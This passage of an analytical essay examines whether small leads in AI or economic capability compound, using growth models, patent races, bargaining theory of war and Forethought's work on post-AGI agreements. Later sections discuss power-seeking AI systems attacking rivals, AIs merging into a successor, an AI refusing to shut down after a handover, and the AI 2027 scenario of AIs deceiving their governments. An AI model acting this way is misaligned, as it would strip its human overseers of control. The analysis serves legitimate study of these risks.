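In all three cases, B follows exactly the same path as A, about 0.05 units of time later. This delay stays the same, but the amount A can grow during it changes. If capability doubles every six months, an agent that is three months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every week, the agent is about 8,000 times as capable as its rival. A lead of a few months in AI development could therefore be minor or overwhelming, depending on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. If each improvement requires training a new system for three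 to six months, a developer that is one month ahead can't complete another cycle before its rival catches up.

### Could one country outgrow the others?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the a = 2 case to national economies. Countries that grow at the same constant percentage rate stay the same size relative to each other. But if AI could do all cognitive and physical work, a country could invest its output in more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to invest. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, and the largest economy would pull away from the others. Forethought calls its conclusions speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

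Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow more as a single economy would. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the other countries traded among themselves, they would form a bloc with 75% that would outgrow the United States. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

With accelerating growth, a bloc with 51% of world output could in principle end up with nearly all of it. If the bloc stopped trading with the other 49% and both sides grew according to the a = 2 equation, its share would eventually reach 99%. By then its economy would be about 2,400 times its original size and the other side's about 25 times, so this outcome requires accelerating growth to continue through an enormous expansion.

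Forethought thinks a country that leads in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Breaking off trade would reduce output, since no country can make advanced computer chips alone. But if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader's share would stay the same, and very fast growth would soon make up for the loss.

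Forethought is more persuaded by the objection that countries can copy each other. The leader has to discover new technologies, while its rivals can steal them, reverse-engineer its products or train their AI systems on the outputs of the leader's systems. The leader's companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

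The growth model can include copying. Suppose the leader's output is x and the follower's is y. Each grows by k times the square of its own output, and the follower also closes a share c of the gap each year by copying. The percentage growth rate of the leader's output minus that of the follower's is then

(x − y)(k − c/y).

The follower catches up in relative terms as long as ky, its growth rate without copying, is less than c, the fraction of the gap that copying closes each year. If copying closes 10% of the gap each year, for example, the follower catches up while its own growth is below 10% a year and falls behind once its own growth is faster. So if growth keeps accelerating, copying at a fixed speed delays the leader's victory but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, copying has to speed up too.

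A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects copying to slow down instead. If AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human employees will know the secrets, and foreign governments won't be able to place human spies among the researchers. The commenter believes even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. This claim is much stronger than Forethought's, and it depends on a large head start.

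A majority bloc might also hesitate to use its advantage. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody gets excluded. Forethought doubts that this would protect the rest of the world from a single country, because that country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

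### Diminishing returns

Growth can also slow as capability rises. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will bring cheap AI models close to the best ones, even if the leading companies increase their spending exponentially.

They measure a language model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Their formula, which comes from earlier research on how models improve with scale, is

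L = 1070 C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7,

where C is the amount of computation used in training. No model can get below 1.7, however large C is.

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who each start with $1,000. One spends the same amount on every new model, and the other multiplies its spending by about 3.57 each year. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, which together make each dollar 3.92 times as effective every year. The formula gives these results:

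| Years | Leader's spending | Fixed-budget loss above 1.7 | Leader's loss above 1.7 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 19 |

The difference peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks, although the leader spends more and more. But the ratio keeps growing, and after 15 years the cheap model has 19 times as much avoidable loss as the expensive one.

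*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a group that includes all three original researchers, shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure. If the measure has an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, both developers approach the limit and the gap closes. If it has no limit, the gap usually persists. Under some technical conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of C, which itself grows extremely slowly.

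The same improvement can look small on one kind of measure and large on the other. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a model fails if it makes one mistake. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.5% a step adds only half a percentage point to the success rate on each step, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computation. The leader can keep adding computation to halve the error rate, and each halving will again double the length of task its models can complete.

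For rivals, what matters is how well they do against each other. In games such as chess, Fogelson and colleagues use a measure of strength in which a player with strength S beats one with strength T in S/(S + T) of games, if there are no draws. They point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat the human world champion at chess, so extra computing power no longer makes much difference to a program's results against people. It can still make a large difference to its results against another program:

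| Strengths of the two programs | Each program's wins against a human of strength 1 | Stronger program's wins against the weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | 91% and 99% | 91% |
| 1,000 and 100,000 | 99.9% and 99.999% | 99% |

The programs' results against people become nearly identical, while their games against each other become more one-sided. This limits how far the *Meek Models* argument applies to rival agents. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that competitive games may be an exception, because an agent can win by finding situations its opponent doesn't know how to handle. They add that returns may diminish again as both agents approach perfect play. The many draws between the best chess programs are consistent with this.

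Fogelson and colleagues also exclude winner-take-all rewards from their framework. If a government awards a contract to the model with the highest test score, a lead of a hundredth of a point is enough to win. The leader can therefore win every time, even as its lead shrinks to almost nothing.

Both papers assume that the leader's spending keeps growing. In practice, revenue from one model helps pay for the next. Fogelson and colleagues note that if better models stop bringing in enough extra revenue, the gap in computing power may shrink. But a leader that keeps its new algorithms secret could slow down the improvements that cheaper models depend on.

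There is little direct evidence on whether the gap is closing. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text) had moved closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by size instead, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

### When a small lead makes the follower give up

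A follower can also decide that the race isn't worth finishing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race in which any head start, however small, makes the other firm quit at once.

Two firms compete for a patent, and each pays a fixed amount for every day of research. A firm's chance of making the discovery on a given day rises with its experience, the total time it has spent on research. One firm working alone can expect a profit, but if both start with no experience and continue until one succeeds, both can expect a loss.

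Suppose a firm with two years' experience would expect to break even against a slightly less experienced rival. If A starts one day before B, A reaches two years a day earlier. From then on A will certainly stay, while B, a day short, would lose money by continuing. B will therefore have to quit, and will probably have wasted all it spent. Since B can foresee this, it does better not to start. B can't drive A out before then, because both firms know that B would be the one to quit later.

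The race ends early even though B's chance of making the discovery first might have been almost 50%. B gives up because it can never overtake A in experience and the patent isn't valuable enough to support two firms. If research were profitable for both firms all the way to the end, neither would quit.

The result changes if B can leapfrog A, meaning that it can take the lead before the race ends. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million and the research has two stages. A firm working alone would spend an average of $60 million on the first stage and $20 million on the second. The daily chance of success stays the same throughout each stage, so a firm's earlier spending doesn't help it until it finishes the first stage. (This example ignores discounting.)

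A firm that is alone in the second stage can expect to gain $80 million. While both firms are in the first stage, each has an even chance of finishing it first. Each spends $30 million on average, because two firms working at once produce the first breakthrough in half the time. Entering the race is therefore worth $10 million to each firm, which is $40 million (half of $80 million) minus the $30 million it spends.

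After one firm makes the first breakthrough, the other would need to spend another $60 million on average to reach the second stage. Even if it got there while the race was still open, it could expect to gain only $40 million, because its rival would be just as likely to win. So it quits. The two firms compete hard while they are level, and the race ends when one takes a large step forward rather than a slight lead.

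If experience also improves the odds in the first stage, the follower's best plan depends on the numbers. It may be to quit at once, to keep trying for a limited time, or to stay in unless the leader makes an early breakthrough.

A small lead can also matter more when firms learn quickly about each other's research, because the leader can respond in time to protect it. If they learn only after a delay, the follower can catch up before the leader responds. Fudenberg and colleagues found that as the delay gets shorter, the result approaches the one in which a tiny head start settles the race.

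Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that, besides any head start, the winner depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient each one is and how efficiently each makes progress. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and the rival affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if at all.

### Growing dominance and catching up

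A follower that doesn't quit may still fall further behind. In Harris and Vickers's later model, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), progress depends partly on chance. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage patent race. The leader's extra effort tends to extend its lead, but if luck brings the follower level, both try harder again.

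*Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested Harris and Vickers's theory in the laboratory and found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race didn't come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. The theory's claim that leaders try harder may therefore overstate how quickly a small lead grows between human competitors.

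Whether the leader or the follower has more reason to invest depends partly on what each would lose or gain if the follower caught up. Suppose two firms each earn $3 million a year when they are level, but if one gets ahead, it earns $8 million and the other nothing. If the follower caught up, the leader would lose $5 million a year and the follower would gain only $3 million, so the leader has more reason to spend. If the leader earned only $5 million, it would lose $2 million when the follower caught up, and the follower would still gain $3 million, so the follower would have more reason to spend.

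The two firms' combined earnings are higher with a gap between them in the first case, and without one in the second. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that competition generally tends to move towards whichever situation gives the firms the higher combined payoff, although other effects can outweigh this tendency.

Size can give the leader another reason to invest. A firm that sells a million units gains $10,000 by cutting its cost per unit by one cent, while a firm that sells 900,000 gains $9,000. Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and Market Dominance*, studied when a firm with lower costs or better products extends its lead through such investment. The follower can have the stronger reason to invest if the same investment achieves more for it. If the smaller firm can cut its cost per unit by two cents for the same money, perhaps by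 copying the leader's methods, it gains $18,000.

### Enough time to attack

A leader with only a small lead might try to disable its rivals before they catch up. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this possibility for AI systems that seek power and can plan strategically. They ask whether one such system would end up in control or several would survive.

In their simplest model, the first system begins preparing an attack as soon as it can, and the second begins preparing a defence after a lag. A successful attack disables the second system permanently. The attack succeeds if

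attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20, the first system wins if the second lags by more than 10 days. If the defence takes only 3 days, the second system must lag by more than 27 days for the first to win. If the attack takes 20 days and the defence takes 30, the attacker wins even with no lag. Two equally advanced systems can therefore end with a single winner if one prepares an attack while the other prepares a defence.

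Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as uncertain. In one of their examples, the average lag is 15, the average attack time is 30 and the average defence time is 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The probability of a single winner is about 0.3%. It would rise to 50% if the average lag were 27, and to 99.7% if it were 39. If the times are in days, adding one day to the average lag raises the probability by about 9 percentage points near the threshold, when the average is 27, but by less than half a point when it is 15.

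These numbers are only illustrative. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, based partly on cybersecurity research. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker can use the flaw the defender missed. With much larger investments, the defender may find and fix nearly all the flaws, which would shift the advantage to defence.

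An agent that could win may still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 1, peace at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. It would therefore attack a single rival that it had a 90% chance of defeating. If it had to defeat five rivals, with an independent 90% chance against each, its chance of defeating all of them would be only 59%, so it would not attack.

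Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give further reasons why a single winner is less likely when there are several rivals. An attacker has to divide its resources and may face attacks from more directions. An agent that isn't sure whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, since a rival might attack first.

Rivals can also join forces to stop a leader they see pulling ahead, as players of multiplayer strategy games often do. A leader with 30% of the total capability is three times as strong as each of seven rivals with 10%, but weaker than any four of them together. The leader can avoid being stopped only if it grows faster than an alliance can form, or if the rivals fail to cooperate.

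### Changes of lead among AI models

There is no sign so far that a small lead among the top AI models has become permanent. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and that, by Epoch's count, the lead changed hands 17 times from then until June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

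This is evidence against strong feedback from a brief lead on the index, but it doesn't show that the companies took equal turns or were equally capable. Release dates alone can make the lead change often. If two companies improve at the same rate and each releases a model every four months, with their releases two months apart, the lead changes every two months although neither company is gaining on the other. The count also doesn't measure how large each lead was, and because it tracks models rather than companies, it may include cases where a company overtook its own earlier model.

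The index compares models that companies developed separately, often using similar methods and hardware. The top model doesn't take computing power from the others, as the winner does in Hibbard's experiments, or attack them, as the leading system may in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. The 17 changes are therefore evidence about competition between companies, not conflict between AI agents.

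## Whether rivals settle or fight when the balance is expected to move

Fighting usually destroys some of what both sides want, so it isn't obvious why two capable rivals would ever fight. But a rival that expects to fall further behind may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

### The case for never fighting

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight a war for the whole $100, which each is equally likely to win. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state. This is their disagreement point, and both do better than fighting under any split that gives each more than $30.

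Rivals of unequal strength can also both prefer a settlement to war. If the prize is $100, war costs each side $20, and A would win 80% of the time, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so both prefer any split that gives A more than $60 and less than $100. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs of war are c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. A one-percentage-point change in A's chance of winning moves this range by $1, so a small difference in strength shifts the settlement slightly.

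Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that even when the prize can't be divided, both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war, because the lottery destroys nothing. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery.

In online debates about advanced AI, some people conclude that sufficiently rational agents would never fight. They reason that if both sides agree on who would probably win, they can divide the resources accordingly and avoid the losses of a fight.

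### Merging into a common successor

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to a mailing list about AI, proposes a way for two AIs to make such an agreement last. They would build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, then transfer all their information and assets to it.

Dai compares this with two companies that can either trade or merge. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs, but the merged company has to keep its managers acting in its owners' interests. A successor AI built to pursue the agreed goal wouldn't have this problem. The two AIs would only need to check its design while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into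 one.

A small difference in the weights can give one AI everything. Suppose each AI wants as many resources as possible for its own project, values every extra unit equally, and the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. The successor maximises the weighted average by giving everything to the first project, because each unit adds 0.51 to the average there and only 0.49 in the second. The second AI would rather fight for a 49% chance of winning. If the AIs have logarithmic utility, like the traders in the betting pool, the successor divides the resources 51 to 49. To avoid a fight, AIs of the first kind would have to build a successor that follows a fixed division or holds a lottery.

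Critics also object that an AI can show a rival false source code, so neither can be sure what the other wants. Each has a reason to exaggerate its strength while they negotiate the weights. If both are supposed to shut down once the successor is running, one of them might not. Supporters reply that the AIs could build the successor in a place both can monitor and hand over their resources gradually. That would help prevent cheating during the handover, but the AIs would still need a way to choose the weights.

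### Hidden strength

Fearon thinks rational states fail to settle for two main reasons. One is that each state has an incentive to misrepresent things about itself that its rivals don't know.

If each state is certain of winning the war over $100, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Rational agents with the same information should make the same estimate, so if they disagree, either they have different information or at least one is reasoning badly. Fearon suspects that bad reasoning may be the more important cause of disagreements about strength. Better reasoners might therefore fight less often, but they still couldn't work out what a rival is hiding by reasoning alone.

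Rivals who agree on the odds can still fight because one doesn't know how much war would cost the other. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a $100 prize, and fighting would cost A $20. A thinks there is a 75% chance that fighting would also cost B $20 and a 25% chance that it would cost B only $5. B will accept $30 if its cost is $20, but needs $45 if its cost is $5. If A offers $45, it keeps $55 for certain. If A offers $30, it keeps $70 three-quarters of the time and gets an average of $30 from war the rest of the time, for an overall average of $60. So A offers $30, and they fight a quarter of the time.

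B can't prevent the war by telling A that fighting would cost B only $5, because B would say the same if the cost were $20. B may also have evidence of its strength that it can't safely reveal. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50%, provided it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces. But Russia would have had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it.

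One proposed solution for AIs is for B to promise A a larger share if an agreed check confirms that A has a hidden advantage. This works only if the check doesn't reveal what the advantage is, and A's agreement to the check already warns B that there is an advantage to look for.

Hidden information explains long wars less well, because after a few years of fighting both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength. Yet Powell cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell also notes that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims.

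### When the stronger side can't promise restraint

Fearon's other main reason for war is that the sides may be unable to commit to an agreement. This can cause a war even if neither side has any secrets.

Suppose two sides divide one unit in each of ten periods. If they go to war, each side loses 0.2 units, and the winner takes the current unit and all later ones. In the first period each side would win with probability 0.5, so war then is worth 10 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 4.8 units to each. From the second period on, one side will be stronger and will make the offers.

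The rising side will then offer only as much as the declining side could get by fighting. If the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.45, fighting for the remaining nine units is worth 9 × 0.45 − 0.2 = 3.85. The most the rising side can add today is the whole of today's unit:

| Declining side's chance of winning from tomorrow | Value of war now | Value of peace from tomorrow | Best total from peace |
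|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.80 | 4.30 | 5.30 |
| 0.45 | 4.80 | 3.85 | 4.85 |
| 0.44 | 4.80 | 3.76 | 4.76 |

If two sides are equal today, at 0.50, and one expects to fall to 0.45, the declining side accepts peace if it gets nearly all of today's unit. If it expects to fall six points, to 0.44, no offer is enough, so it attacks.

If both sides could commit to sharing every unit equally, each would get 5 instead of 4.8. But the rising side would have no reason to keep that promise tomorrow. The declining side can prefer war even without expecting an attack because, as Fearon puts it, it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

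The rising side can sometimes benefit from limiting its growth. If its rival's chance falls only to 0.45 instead of 0.44, the rising side can keep the peace by giving up 0.95 of today's unit, and it gets 5.2 over the ten periods, compared with 4.8 from the war. Fearon sees something similar in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

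### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell derives a general condition for this kind of war. Fighting is unavoidable if the amount the rising side can secure by fighting increases from one period to the next by more than the surplus from peace. The surplus is what is left of the total after giving each side what it could get by fighting now.

In the example, the surplus is 10 − 4.8 − 4.8 = 0.4. The rising side can get 4.8 from war today, or 9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 5.2 from war tomorrow if its chance of winning rises to 0.6, a gain equal to the whole surplus. So if the declining side's chance falls below 0.40, war is unavoidable whoever makes the offers. If it falls to between 0.40 and about 0.444, the two sides stay at peace if the declining side makes tomorrow's offers, because it can then keep the surplus, but they fight if the rising side makes them.

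A smaller shift is enough to cause war when there are more periods, because a concession in one period can't make up for worse terms in all the periods that follow. With 100 periods instead of ten, a shift of just over half a point causes war if the rising side makes the offers, and a shift of about one point does so if the declining side makes them.

But a fixed cost of 0.2 is tiny compared with 100 units. Powell also considers wars that destroy a fraction of everything the sides are dividing, now and in the future. When the declining side makes the offers, both sides are very patient and war destroys 10%, the declining side's chance of winning has to fall by more than 11 points to cause a war. If war destroys more than a third, even a fall from 50% to zero won't cause one. The declining side can still threaten a ruinous war tomorrow, and it gets a share of the gains from avoiding one. This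 protection disappears if the rising side makes all the offers.

A gradual shift is less dangerous than a sudden one. Suppose the declining side's chance falls from 0.50 to 0.44 over three periods, two points at a time. The rising side can keep the peace by giving the declining side 0.68 of the unit in the first period, 0.64 in the second and 0.60 in the third. The total fall is the same as the one that caused a war, but each step is small enough for the rising side to compensate.

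Powell shows that two other causes of war work in the same way. One is an advantage from striking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both live in peace than have a gunfight. Cooperating as long as the rival does works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a gunslinger killed by the first shot can't retaliate.

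In the $100 example, suppose whichever side attacks first wins 75% of the time. Attacking first is then worth $75 − $20 = $55, so each side needs at least $55 to hold back, and together they need $110, more than there is to divide. If attacking first gives a 65% chance, each needs only $45, and an even split is stable. Powell treats this as a shift in power because a side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first.

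The other cause is a concession that makes the next demand harder to refuse. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Powell reports that Fearon later found such concessions don't lead to war if each small one changes the balance only slightly. The danger arises when a small transfer, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly.

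Some historical evidence suggests that an expected shift in power can lead to war, but other explanations are hard to rule out. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia was becoming too strong, which made them more willing to risk war. But they also seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, so Fearon doesn't think the expected shift caused the war by itself.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations to states racing to build artificial superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state succeeds. Powell's condition suggests that this risk arises only if the rival expects a large and sudden loss of power, sees it coming in time to attack, and expects the war to destroy less than the rival would lose in the future peace.

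### When winning brings a lasting advantage

War can also be worthwhile when nobody expects the balance to move by itself. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, model rivals for whom doing better today means doing better tomorrow. If they settle, they share what is available now but give up the chance of a permanent advantage. Skaperdas (2006) contrasts war, which can reward the winner far into the future, with "armed peace", which tends to preserve the status quo.

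A permanent advantage can't by itself make war better for both sides on average, because one side's gain is the other's loss. But Powell points out that states may prefer war if keeping the peace by deterring an attack forever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat.

To add this cost to the ten-period example, suppose the odds stay at 50–50 but each side must spend 0.1 on arms in every period of peace. An equal split then leaves each side with 0.4 a period, or 4 in total. Fighting now is still worth 4.8 to each, assuming the winner no longer needs arms. No other split would satisfy both sides, because together they get only 8 from peace and 9.6 from war.

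With only one period, peace would give each side 0.4 and war 0.3. With two periods, peace and war would be equally good, and with three or more, war would be better. Garfinkel and Skaperdas likewise find that war becomes more likely as the future becomes more important. Patience makes getting rid of the rival more attractive here, whereas it supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

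The rivals would avoid both costs if they could agree to disarm and each could check that the other had done so. With no spending on arms, an equal split would be worth 5 to each, which is more than they would get from war. So the war in this example also happens because they cannot make a binding agreement.

### Agreeing before the winner is known

Rivals might agree more easily while neither knows who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal between the United States and China before AI very rapidly accelerates technology. Each side starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other will be left with 1. They could instead agree to have 5,000 each.

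Forethought assumes that both sides have logarithmic utility, so each values going from 1 unit to 100 as much as going from 100 to 10,000. An even chance of 1 or 10,000 units is therefore worth only as much to either side as a certain 100, which is one-fiftieth of the guaranteed 5,000.

This large gain comes entirely from dislike of risk, because the race in the example doesn't destroy anything. If a side valued every unit equally, it would value the race at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to accept 5,000. If its utility were the square root of its resources, it would value the race at about 2,550 units. Real governments might fall anywhere in this range, or care mostly about having more than their rival.

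Waiting reduces the gain from a deal. The table shows how many of the 10,000 units would be left after giving each side just enough to make it indifferent to racing:

| Stronger side's chance of winning the race | Units left over |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Suppose the odds are even today, but news tomorrow will give one side or the other a 90% chance of winning. A deal today saves 9,800 units, while a deal tomorrow saves only 6,016. Forethought shows that the expected gain shrinks with delay whatever the starting odds. A side already ahead may want to wait for a better offer, but the weaker side can offer it enough to sign now.

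A deal also changes how much a small difference matters. If one side has a 51% chance of winning the race, it still ends with one side holding 10,000 units and the other 1. If the sides instead bargain and reach Nash's solution, the stronger side gets about 50.9% of the units.

The deal then has to last after the uncertainty is gone. Suppose a side that breaks it gets 10,000 units if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. With logarithmic utility, it should keep its 5,000 unless its chance of success is above about 92%. So the dislike of risk that makes the deal attractive also protects it for a while. But if one side becomes almost certain that it could take everything, only enforcement can hold it to the deal.

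### Verification and joint control

No government or court can force two great powers to keep such an agreement. Forethought considers several substitutes.

The two sides could grow in step, with each ready to retaliate if the other starts to pull ahead. This works only if each can observe the other's capabilities, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Under their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to monitor each other's weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that both countries would remain vulnerable to retaliation. But if one side can build a decisive technology in secret, its rival may find out too late to retaliate.

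Each side could instead give an AI system control of weapons or other means of punishment, with instructions to punish any breach, including one by its own side. Each side would still have to verify that the other's AI system will follow those instructions.

A shorter agreement does less damage if it turns out to be a mistake. But a side that has become stronger will demand better terms when the agreement expires, and both sides may race to improve their position before then. A series of short agreements therefore loses much of the benefit of settling before the winner is known.

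The most ambitious solution is for both sides to build an enforcer together, such as an AI-controlled military force strong enough to punish either of them. In the past, whoever captured such a force would have gained enormous power. Forethought suggests that the two sides could design an AI enforcer to be easy to verify and hard to tamper with. Forethought is unsure whether any of these arrangements would work, but is more hopeful than not. Leaders might also refuse to trust an untested method.

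Building a common enforcer or successor can shift the balance. If A hands over half its computers before B hands over any, B may do better by attacking than by keeping its promise. Small, matched transfers would reduce this temptation, provided no single transfer changes the odds abruptly. Dai also describes a way to merge without building a new AI, in which all members of a group replace their goals with a common one. A trusted third party might enforce the change, but there is no third party when only two groups are left.

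*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, imagines a deal of this kind. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor. The two governments think it will enforce peace between their countries, but it serves the goals of the two AIs. The story illustrates how a merger might work, but it is not evidence that one is feasible, because it assumes that the AIs can agree on terms and trust the result.

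A settlement between AIs may leave out everyone else. David Brin proposes that AIs of roughly equal strength keep each other in check, but this requires them to remain rivals. If they can merge easily, equal strength no longer provides that check. Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, adds that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. AIs under human control might therefore be at a disadvantage against AIs that are free to combine.
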